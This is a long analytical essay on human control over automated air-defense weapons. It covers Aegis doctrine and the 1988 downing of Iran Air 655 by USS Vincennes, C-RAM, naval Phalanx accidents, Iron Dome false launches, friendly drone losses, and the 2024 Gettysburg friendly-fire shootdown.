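When the cruise missile meets the last condition, it is about 80 seconds from the ship. The computer needs almost none of that time, because the captain decided weeks earlier that anything so low, fast and silent was probably a missile. The captain could take advice on that judgment and have the crew test it, whereas a Patriot crew had to accept or reject the software's classification of a target as it approached.

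To save the Navy jet, someone has to know that a jet is due back and that its transponder has failed, but the doctrine statement uses neither fact. The captain could exempt the return route, but then a missile flying along that route would be exempt too. The crew therefore has to veto firings in cases the captain did not foresee, which the crew may not have foreseen either.

### The key and the people around it

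The ship cannot launch a missile without a physical key, which the tactical action officer normally controls. When the key is on red, no electrical power can reach the missile to launch it, and when it is on green, the weapons are live. On arriving in a new region, the crew activates its statements with the key on red or removed and watches whether ordinary traffic would trigger a shot. The crew can thus safely find a statement that would have shot down a scheduled airliner.

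Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center, had a crew demonstrate each setting to Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took less than a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. Under Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key to green. In a final run, the crew pressed a button after launch, and the missile destroyed itself a few seconds later.

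The Auto-Special demonstration followed the same sequence as the launch that killed Nathan White, in which making the weapon ready also fired it. This can still happen with the Navy's key, but its users are better able to avoid it than the tactical director was in 2003, because the captain who activated the statement is usually in the same room as the officer with the key, and both have practiced the sequence.

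A crew can also put a weapon on "hold fire", which keeps it from firing but leaves its automatic mode switched on. The cruiser USS Vincennes had one of its close-in guns set this way on July 3, 1988, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes in unusual detail who does what in a combat information center, the darkened room from which an Aegis crew fights.

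Vincennes had 17 positions in its main air defense team. An identification supervisor judged what each track was, and a tactical information coordinator kept the track data current and reported it over the internal voice circuit. The anti-air warfare coordinator ordered missiles against a target, and a missile system supervisor pressed the button that authorized firing. A more senior air warfare officer sat beside the captain and advised him. The captain made the final decision and, that day, turned the key himself. At least three people had to act before a missile could launch, and each could have refused.

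### Iran Air 655

That morning Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, on a routine flight to Dubai. Its route led toward the ship. Following a standing rule, the crew labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, so a judgment made beforehand already limited the captain's choices.

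About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor saw an IFF reply in Mode 2, a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. The supervisor had pointed his IFF equipment at the airport when the airliner took off and kept it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered during that time. The main computer never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner. It recorded only Mode 3, which civilian aircraft use and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used too.

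The ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings without making clear which aircraft it was addressing, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. The pilot's silence was weak evidence of hostility, for much the same reason as the Tornado's unanswered IFF query.

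At 20 miles, Rogers held fire against his air warfare officer's advice, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Judging by the recorded speeds, this gave the crew about another minute and a half. During that time, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, which suggested an attack, although it was still climbing. Rogers turned the key, and two missiles left the ship when the airliner was 10 miles away. They hit it at 8 miles, about 20 seconds later, and killed all 290 people on board.

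Vincennes had been turning hard at 30 knots to aim its one working gun, throwing books and equipment off the consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the boats. After learning that the aircraft might be a threat, he had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, several times longer than either estimate for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Rogers might have had more time if his ship had been farther from the airfield. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that operating close to an airfield wastes much of the warning from a ship's long-range radar. Roberts (1992) reviewed the later accounts in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* and wrote that Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters. Some of the decisions that mattered most for the human veto may therefore have come before the airliner took off, when the ship went after the boats.

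### How a climb became a descent

The ship's tapes show a steady climb, and reports from the frigate USS Sides confirm it. Fogarty concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". On this account, the coordinator was so convinced he was seeing an F-14 that he unconsciously made the evidence fit. The coordinator also thought the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, so he took on some of the leadership himself, and by the end he was shouting.

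Fogarty mentioned a simpler possibility, that someone confused range with altitude. The recorded figures make this plausible:

| Range to the ship (nautical miles) | Actual altitude (feet) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 11,230 |
| 14 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 |
| 10 | 12,950 |

Anyone who misread the left column as altitude in thousands of feet would have seen a descent from 16,000 to 10,000 feet. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, described the coordinator as reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. A range in miles, misread as thousands of feet of altitude, would fall at exactly that rate.

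Rogers rejected the stress explanation, quoting a draft report by the Navy's medical team that called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would misread their displays in the same way. The objection is reasonable, but some of the five may have been remembering something that happened later. The air control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. Others may have repeated what they had heard on the voice circuit.

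Roberts also describes a theory by Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who wrote a thesis on the case. She argued that the computer had mixed up the track numbers of the airliner and a Navy attack jet that really was descending, so operators who called up the number saw correct data for the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. The airliner's original number, 4474, later belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and Vincennes reported its target's speed as 445 knots when the airliner was flying at about 380. But the published timeline shows only one operator calling up the old number, for five seconds, and Fogarty ruled out two tracks sharing a number. Confusion of range and altitude better explains the coordinator's reports, because it accounts for the rate of descent and requires only one person to make the initial mistake.

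The Navy's reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been "pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Rogers had heard the F-14 label before he held fire at 20 miles, so something later changed his mind, possibly the reported altitude or the shrinking distance to the aircraft.

### Correct data and a wrong decision

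The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer. On Vincennes, the computer had the correct altitude and IFF code, but crew members reported both incorrectly to Captain Rogers. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data.

The air warfare officer beside Rogers could have exposed the false descent by checking the altitude on a small readout directly in front of him, which was much easier than any check available to the crew that fired on the Tornado. He did not look because people he trusted were telling him the altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them", he testified. His error resembles automation bias, except that he trusted his colleagues rather than a machine.

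Sides is a useful comparison with Vincennes, as Alpha Battery is for the F/A-18, because it had the same kind of information but nobody aboard thought the aircraft was going to attack them. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting radar signals. Two of his crew identified it as a civilian flight and said they told the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it.

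Scharre argues that more automation might have saved the airliner, since under a well-written doctrine statement Aegis should not have fired at an aircraft on a civilian route with a civilian IFF code. The invented statement above would have spared it, because the figures given there for the climbing airliner are those of Iran Air 655 when Vincennes fired. But Rogers was worried about an F-14, and Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack the ship. A captain with that fear might well have written a broader statement that also covered the airliner. Fogarty's report has a section on the doctrine that Vincennes was using, but censors removed it from the public version.

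The contrast with Patriot also has a limit. Crowe stressed that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The computer measured the airliner accurately but had no correct label for Rogers to accept. The large screens he was watching also could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on someone reading it aloud. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected track. He also wanted exercises in which target drones imitated airliners among the attackers, which would have given crews practice in holding fire.

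He found no negligence and recommended no punishment. Crist still sent the air warfare officer a letter of censure for passing on information without checking it, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

### How Army and Navy practice differ

In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that the Navy learned from Vincennes and now uses automation more safely than the Army did in 2003. The services differed in several ways:

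| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Person deciding | In the Tornado case, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training | The captain, who in Galluch's case had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships |
| People on watch | Two at consoles and one on the radios | Ten or twelve, by Galluch's count |
| Usual setting | Automatic, the default in Army guidance from 2002 | No weapons doctrine active unless the captain expects a fight |
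| Testing | The Army left some known classification errors in place | The Navy tests the system ashore, and crews test their own statements on arrival |

Rank matters partly because a captain has the authority to refuse a shot and will still be responsible for the system the next day, but frequent use of the system probably matters more. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system constantly at sea and get regular feedback on their performance, whereas deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He called the Army's training a "sham environment" and said that commanders had a reason to keep it easy, because the Army judged them by their number of qualified crews. He described senior Navy officers as "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes.

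The Navy had an advantage in testing before that fear arose. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, explains that the Navy assembled and tested Aegis at a site on land before installing it, simulating some of the weapons. On most other ships of the time, the major parts were first connected on board. Scharre also points to the Navy's submarines, sixteen of which sank outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The Navy began a safety program in 1963, and by 2003 it had not lost a submarine certified under that program.

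However, Vincennes already had most of these advantages. Its captain was senior, and his air warfare officer had spent five years on the ship. The Navy had rated the crew at the highest level of readiness, and they had recently done three exercises on the rules of engagement, though the anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for the job. One officer on the larger team suggested the right answer, but others spread the wrong one. A larger team can add chances to veto a shot only if its members check the data separately.

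Scharre would reply that the culture he admires came after 1988, and he notes that nearly 30 years passed without a similar incident. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, and such months lengthen the record without testing it much. As with Patriot, the share of engagements that were mistakes would be a more useful figure. The record also ended in 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet.

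*Machine Failing* raises a different objection, that explanations based on a service's culture start too late. Ding argues that the Navy and the Army both bought software through a process that brought in operators only near the end, when changing a confusing display was expensive. He applies this to Vincennes, Patriot and the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. In its own review of that crash, the Navy criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on the crew. McCain was an Aegis ship, so the Navy had not applied whatever caution it had learned about its missiles to its steering controls. Ding's argument fits the altitude readout on Vincennes well, but it does less to explain why an officer ignored a number in front of him.

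Faster software updates may make the crew's own tests more important. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* reports that the Navy updated Aegis software at sea in 2024. A captain who approved firing rules under the old version would want to test them again under the new one.

Galluch's account describes practice before 2018. Since then, ships under missile and drone attack in the Red Sea have had more reason to activate their statements. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person triggering each shot. The listing doesn't show how often captains have allowed Aegis to fire this way. Even a count of automatic shots would leave out the captains who activated Auto-Special but kept the key on red.

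## C-RAM and Iron Dome: what operators can stop in a few seconds

An Aegis captain decides weeks in advance what the computer may shoot at, and may still have a minute or more to act when a target appears. A base's defenders have less than half a minute to respond to a mortar round fired from a mile away. The U.S. Army's C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome work within such short intervals, and both keep a person somewhere in the firing sequence. Their mistakes have mostly done little harm, more because of what the systems shoot at and what else is in the air than because of the person.

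### A naval gun on land

The Army started its counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) program in May 2004, when insurgents were firing at its bases in Iraq, and made its first interception in March 2006 (Rider, 2008, *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*). The system combines radars that detect rounds in flight, a command system that merges the radars' tracks, loudspeakers, and the Phalanx, a six-barrel gun with its own radar. Warships carry the Phalanx as a last defense against missiles.

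A mortar round coasts along an arc once it leaves the tube, so a radar that has tracked it for a few seconds can calculate where it came from and where it will land. If the round is heading for the base, loudspeakers sound "incoming" and people take cover. The gun can hit the round only while it is within range, a period called the engagement window. According to Naval Gazing, a blog about warships, the naval version of the gun opens fire at 2,000 yards (about 1.8 kilometers).

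The naval gun fires solid armor-piercing rounds, and the ones that miss fall into the sea. Over a city, falling rounds would endanger the people below, so C-RAM uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, as Murdoc (2005) explained in *R2-D2 vs. Mortar Rounds*. The U.S. Army (2013) described an exercise in which a single four-second burst fired 300 of these rounds. An aircraft flying between the gun and the place where the rounds explode could still be hit.

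### Who gives the order to fire

The clearest account of a C-RAM crew at work is Hiatt (2010), *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*, which describes a unit at the complex in Baghdad. The unit's commander explained that soldiers in an engagement center process the tracks. An officer called the battle captain gives the command to fire if "the air space is clear" and the tracked object meets the known criteria for a rocket or mortar round. The crew fires the guns remotely. An armed sailor stands at each gun around the clock, mainly to guard and repair it.

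Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, likewise describes a human operator "certifying the target". In both accounts the gun fires only if a person approves, so that person gives consent rather than merely holding a veto over an automatic shot. Defense One (2025) reports that the Navy's version of the Phalanx can detect fast incoming objects and shoot at them without human permission, and the security scholar Tom Watts told the British Parliament much the same in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. But both are describing a setting of the naval gun, which isn't evidence of how Army crews used the gun on land.

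A person has to approve a C-RAM shot, but the computer can still stop it, which reverses the arrangement in Patriot's automatic mode. The program's director told Rider that by 2008 C-RAM had "automatically aborted" some engagements because its rounds might have endangered friendly aircraft.

The director did not explain how the check worked. Northrop Grumman, which makes the command software, says in its sales document *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control* (2020) that the software has included fratricide prevention since 1993 and that the company has updated the algorithms as threats changed. The document gives no error rate, but it makes the sensible point that clearing the airspace requires more than knowing where everything is at one moment. A helicopter flying at 60 meters per second covers 240 meters during a four-second burst, so the computer has to project its path as well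 as the shells'.

A computer is well suited to this calculation, which is simpler than the one Patriot's computer had to make. To keep the gun from hitting an aircraft, the computer needs the aircraft's path, but not which side it belongs to. The system would still hold fire for an aircraft with a dead transponder, like the Tornado, as long as a radar detected it and the software applied the check to every aircraft. The public accounts don't confirm that the software applied the check this broadly, and the data sheet also mentions friend-or-foe identification.

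Refusing to fire also does less harm than it would on Patriot, because the alarm does not depend on the gun. A crew that held fire over a doubtful track could still send everyone to shelter. Rider reported more than 1,500 local warnings and 100 interceptions by the spring of 2008. This ratio is a poor measure of how well the gun worked, because seven bases had the warning system but only one also had the gun, according to a Pentagon test report for 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*.

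None of these Army accounts mentions the land gun hitting a friendly aircraft, but articles by military public affairs staff would be unlikely to report it. The Pentagon report called C-RAM's tactics "ad hoc", worked out in demonstrations and in the war zone, so crews outside Baghdad may have followed different rules. The Army still uses the gun, and an air defense brigade held a live-fire exercise with it in August 2025, according to CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise*.

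### Eleven seconds for a mortar round

Hiatt gave C-RAM operators between 3 and 30 seconds to react. A simple calculation gives a similar range. Ignoring air resistance, and assuming that the mortar and its target are at the same height:

flight time = √(2 × range × tangent of the launch angle ÷ gravity)

A round fired from 2 kilometers away at an angle of 60 degrees is in the air for √(2 × 2,000 × 1.73 ÷ 9.8), or about 27 seconds. The table subtracts every delay that doesn't depend on a person. The gun's three-second reaction time is Naval Gazing's figure for the naval version, and the burst length comes from the Army's 2013 exercise. The other delays and the rocket's average speed of 300 meters per second are assumptions.

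| Seconds | Mortar, 2 km away | Mortar, 1 km away | Rocket, 5 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 19 | 17 |
| Radar detects the round and predicts its path | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gun turns and locks on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First shells reach the round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Burst | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Margin before impact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for a person | 11 | 3 | 1 |

A crew could gain three seconds by letting the gun turn while the battle captain decides, but no column would have room for the 15-second radio call in the Patriot budget. The captain has time to look at a screen and speak one order. This is close to the mechanical switch-pressing that Hawley criticized in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. It is more defensible here because the captain has a narrower decision to make and can use the screen to check whether the computer's criteria are met and the line of fire is empty.

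*C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets* (Lawrence, 2009) describes a private, Dustin Clark, who had watched the sky over a base in southern Iraq for six months of silent shifts when the warning system went off. Within seconds he was tracking the rockets, and he then sounded the alarm. This is one soldier in an Army news story, but he had the kind of quiet watch that General Vane worried about, and the long wait did not keep him from noticing the warning at once. He did not have to work out whether the warning was false.

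### When the naval Phalanx hit the wrong thing

The naval gun has a longer public record of failures, partly because ships sometimes leave it in automatic mode. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts how a British destroyer's crew saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri released chaff, radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles, and it fell between the two ships. Jarrett's Phalanx, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff, and some of its rounds hit Missouri. The Navy reported only superficial damage.

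The gun's automation failed by identifying a decoy as a missile, but people had raised the false alarm and left the gun in automatic with a friendly ship beyond the decoy. A stop button would not have helped much, because early versions of the Phalanx fired 50 rounds a second. A sailor who needed two seconds to notice the mistake and react would have stopped the gun after 100 rounds. To protect Missouri, someone would have had to block the gun from firing in that direction before the chaff went up.

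On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a U.S. Navy A-6 attack jet with a Phalanx while the jet was towing a target for the ship. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan accidentally downs U.S. fighter* (1996). That October, the newspaper's *Human error cited in downing of Navy plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before the ship had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to catch the mistake.

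How badly the officer mistimed the order depends on the length of the tow cable, which officials disagreed about. In The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 meters. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 meters per second. At that speed, a target 2.5 miles back would have passed any point 23 seconds after the jet, so an officer who waited could easily have separated them. The gap would have been only half a second if the target was 100 meters back, too short for any officer to time the order. The inquiry's verdict therefore makes more sense if the American figure is right.

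The exercise was meant to measure how quickly the ship could respond, which gave the crew a reason to hurry. The gun tracked the jet instead of a reflective target, but it fired only after a person ordered it to. The main fault was therefore human timing, and requiring consent did not prevent it.

A crew that keeps the gun switched off until someone is sure runs the opposite risk. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the crew had placed its Phalanx in standby. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer directing the ship's weapons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. A second missile followed 20 to 30 seconds after the first. In theory, that was enough time to switch the gun to automatic, but the crew would have had to do it just after the first missile hit their ship.

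### Rockets that Iron Dome leaves alone

Iron Dome uses guided missiles instead of a gun, so it reaches much farther. Israel put it into service in April 2011. In 2018 each battery had a radar and three or four launchers, each with 20 interceptor missiles, and could hit projectiles between 4 and 70 kilometers away (Ahronheim, 2018, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*).

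The computer often decides not to fire, because it predicts where each rocket will land and normally lets those headed for open ground fall. In the simple model used above for mortar rounds, the distance a projectile travels varies with the square of its speed. A 2 percent error in the measured speed therefore changes the predicted range by about 4 percent, or 200 meters for a rocket that flies 5 kilometers. A rocket heading for a field may look like one heading for the village next to it, so someone has to decide how much doubt justifies an interception.

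In two days of fighting in May 2019, militants in Gaza launched 690 rockets and Iron Dome intercepted 240, according to Israel Defense Forces (IDF) figures reported by Janes. The IDF gave a success rate of 86 percent against rockets fired at urban areas. If that rate covers every rocket the batteries tried to hit, they fired at about 280 and did not fire at roughly 410, or 60 percent of the total. No crew could look up each impact point on a map during such a barrage, so the computer has to make most of the decisions not to fire.

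It is less clear what the crew does when the computer proposes a launch, and IDF officers have described it in two ways. After a mistaken launch in 2018, one senior officer said "the system engages in response to a trajectory", while Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded the air defenses, said the troops had "exercised discretion" (Guttman, 2018, *IDF official*). Haimovich also told reporters "we had five seconds to decide". Ahronheim reported that he praised the battery commander's decision to intercept.

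A person therefore almost certainly has the means to stop a launch, and probably approved that one. It's less clear whether Iron Dome always waits for approval or whether crews switch it to automatic during heavy barrages. The statements cited here come from commanders defending a decision, and none comes from a soldier at a console. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, also found public information on the autonomy of 28 air defense systems vague and sometimes contradictory, and could not be sure what rules crews were following.

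### Ten interceptors for machine-gun fire

The launch that Haimovich was defending took place late on March 25, 2018. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was holding a military exercise, and some of its machine-gun fire went toward Israel. Iron Dome batteries launched interceptors one after another, although nobody had fired a rocket. Sirens sounded across the area, and thousands of people ran to shelters. Guttman and Ahronheim report 10 interceptors, but Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20. At roughly $50,000 each, they cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

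The IDF said there had been no human or technical error. It had raised the system's sensitivity beforehand because it expected unrest at the border. Zitun reports in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* that the radars mistook the bullets for rockets heading toward Zikim, an Israeli community about 5 kilometers from the source. Haimovich said the object "acted ballistically" and that at the time he did not care whether it was a mortar round, a rocket or a bullet.

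Bullets follow an arc, so the system may have predicted the path roughly correctly and mainly misidentified what was flying along it. Nobody has explained how a battery commander could have told bullets from a rocket in five seconds. If the screen showed an object heading for Zikim, requiring the commander's consent was not much of a safeguard. It may have been a better one for the later launches, because a commander who had already seen several interceptors hit nothing would have had some reason to stop. But real rockets also arrive in salvos, and the first interceptors can miss.

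Something similar had happened on November 17, 2015, when a battery near Ashkelon fired one interceptor after gunfire inside Gaza. The interceptor exploded in midair once it became clear there was no target. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed the launch to high sensitivity after recent upgrades. The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms 'unnecessarily' sound in Sderot, border towns* described another occasion when machine-gun fire set off the alarms but Iron Dome did not launch, which the IDF said followed its protocol. The system or its crew can thus warn people on weaker evidence than it takes to fire.

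Haimovich said that in quiet times he would intercept threats that he would ignore in a war. He had plenty of interceptors and expected a wasted one to hurt nobody. Base rates alone would favor the opposite policy, because real rockets are rarest in quiet times and a larger share of the alarms are false. But if a mistaken shot kills no one, the formula for the best veto threshold gives an infinite value, so only certainty that the alarm is false would justify holding fire on grounds of human life alone.

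The launches had consequences beyond the price of the missiles. Gross noted that false alarms may make people slower to take shelter. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions that night, and judging by its statement, the IDF may still have believed the gunfire was aimed at Israel. The calculation that favors launching also no longer holds when a friendly aircraft is near the interceptor's path, because the interceptor could hit it.

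### The F-15 that an abort may have saved

In May 2021, during 11 days of fighting with Hamas, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15. The crew on the ground noticed the mistake and ordered the missile to destroy itself seconds before impact, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021). The aircrew learned of it only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage on the fuselage.

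If this account is right, it is a rare documented case of the last form of the human veto working. Nobody managed it with either Patriot shot in 2003, perhaps because something different went wrong. Israel National News, citing Israel's Channel 12, reported that the battery had aimed the interceptor at a rocket, but the missile changed direction and locked on to the jet when it flew into the area. If so, the operators' display could have been correct all along, and they would have seen the interceptor turn away from a rocket toward an aircraft, a clue that the crew that shot down the Tornado did not have.

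Israel Hayom instead wrote that the missile targeted the F-15 by mistake, without mentioning a rocket. The EurAsian Times' *IAF' F-15 Fighter Jet Almost Shot-Down By Israeli Iron Dome* quotes a second television report that called it "a miracle that no one got hurt", which makes a skillful rescue seem less likely. The IDF confirmed the incident but has not published its investigation. The shrapnel suggests that the missile exploded very close to the jet, so another second or two of hesitation might have been too long.

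Iron Dome also shot down one of Israel's own Skylark surveillance drones in the same fighting, as an IDF spokesperson confirmed in The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones*. The operators had mistaken it for a hostile aircraft, according to a Haaretz report relayed by DefenseMirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone*. Iron Dome also intercepted an enemy drone in combat for the first time during that 11-day conflict.

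The one death in this record came from a different kind of failure, an interceptor going astray, which a correct decision to fire can't prevent. In August 2024, during an exchange of fire with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, an interceptor crashed into an Israeli Navy patrol boat, killing a sailor, David Moshe Ben Shitrit, and wounding two others. The IDF called it a "rare Iron Dome malfunction", according to All Israel News. It's unclear whether anyone could have aborted the missile.

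False launches continued in 2026. Israel National News reported that a battery mistakenly launched an interceptor on July 28 in response to Israeli artillery fire. On August 5 it reported another launch at Israeli fire in southern Lebanon. A third launch, on September 5, was aimed at what an IDF statement called a "false target", later identified as Israeli fire in southern Gaza. The IDF attributed a fourth launch, on September 25, to a false identification in southern Lebanon. Each report mentions a single interceptor. Only the September 5 launch was clearly from Iron Dome, which NEWSru.co.il (2026) named in its report.

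### Why these mistakes usually cost less than Patriot's

Four mistaken launches in two months suggest that the system is not especially good at telling friend from foe. At least three of the four were aimed at Israel's own shells, which follow the same kind of arc as the enemy's and carry no transponder. The mistakes did little harm because an artillery shell has no crew.

C-RAM and Iron Dome also benefit from being designed for targets with distinctive trajectories. A crewed aircraft doesn't climb and fall like a mortar round, so both systems can rule out most aircraft by trajectory without identifying them. Patriot relied on trajectory too, but its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. Trajectory criteria protect aircraft only if aircraft never fly a matching path and the radar measures the path correctly.

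Range makes a larger difference. When the Patriot missile hit the Tornado, the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, far beyond the reach of a Phalanx. A gun that reaches 2 kilometers covers about 13 square kilometers of ground, which a base can keep clear of aircraft or at least watch closely. A missile with a range of 70 kilometers covers more than 1,200 times that area. A crew with a short-range weapon also has fewer chances to make a mistake, because fewer aircraft come within reach.

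Routing aircraft away from the line of fire can take the place of a veto in the final seconds, much as a Patriot hold zone does, and planners have hours to arrange it. If the area is empty, a battle captain who approves a false track wastes some ammunition. But this protection requires everyone to follow the plan and the crew to know about exceptions, such as a medical helicopter that has to take off during an attack. C-RAM's automatic check covers some of these cases, if its radars can detect the helicopter.

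Israel could not clear the airspace in this way in 2021. Its air force was attacking Gaza through the same airspace Iron Dome was firing into, and the IDF said it had to fly those missions while "simultaneously intercepting thousands of missiles". According to The EurAsian Times, Israel also kept its skies open to civilian flights because it trusted Iron Dome to distinguish hostile aircraft from friendly ones. The F-15 survived, but its crew depended on an abort with seconds to spare.

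### Drones that look like friendly drones

Drones remove much of this advantage. A hostile drone flies much like a friendly one, so a defense that fires at drones has to judge identity and can't rely on the shape of the flight path, as it can with a mortar round. Small drones often can't carry IFF equipment, so a battery may get no reply from a friendly one, just as the Patriot battery got none from the Tornado with the failed transponder.

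In May 2024 Michael Pruden, a U.S. Marine Corps officer who works on air command and control, told a conference that 40 percent of the drones Israel had knocked out were its own. *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* (Trevithick, 2024) notes that he did not say where or over what period. The figure isn't specific to Iron Dome and seems to include other weapons, since Pruden described front-line troops shooting at any small drone they can't immediately identify. If the figure is roughly right, it is more than twice the 18 percent share of friendly targets in Patriot engagements in 2003, though perhaps only because Israel had far more drones in the air than its enemies did.

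Iron Dome certainly caused some of these losses. In the fighting with Hezbollah, an interceptor destroyed a Skylark that an Israeli artillery unit had launched to watch the border, because the air defenses mistook it for a Hezbollah drone. Senior officers quoted in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* said it was one of several such losses, though the IDF had not published a total.

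More time alone would not solve this. A drone flying at 20 meters per second takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometer, longer than the mortar round's flight, but defenders may not see a small one until it is much closer. Pruden said they often have only seconds between detection and attack. Even with a full minute, an operator would need to ask someone who knew whether the drone was friendly, and Pruden's main worry was that small units will launch thousands of drones without telling the air defenders. Clearing the airspace doesn't work either, because ground units need their drones overhead at the same time and place as the enemy's.

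An army can decide to live with these losses, since a small drone is cheap and carries nobody. Crews who get used to shooting first at slow, unidentified objects may be slower to hold fire when one of them is a helicopter, although none of these cases shows this happening. Holding fire too readily is also dangerous. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone that was due back (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

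## Friendly fire when a person makes the decision: the Red Sea in 2024 and the Gulf in 2026

Requiring a person to decide on every shot does not always prevent friendly fire, whether or not automation caused the 2003 shootdowns. On December 22, 2024, the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire at two U.S. Navy F/A-18F jets that were coming in to land on the carrier his ship was protecting. One missile destroyed its target and the other narrowly missed. In 2026 the United States lost four more jets to friendly fire around the Persian Gulf. People probably decided to fire in those cases too, but much less is public about them.

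### Two missiles in about a minute

Gettysburg directed air defense for the group of ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that was attacking ships from Yemen. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out, according to Air Force Times.

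On the evening of December 21, the strike group attacked Houthi targets for the first time. The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones (Fabey, *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*). An American official told The War Zone that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

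The first jet Gettysburg fired at was a tanker that had been refueling other aircraft. Its two-man crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned toward them. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot asked, "Are you seeing this?" and the weapons officer replied that he was watching it. They ejected just before the missile hit.

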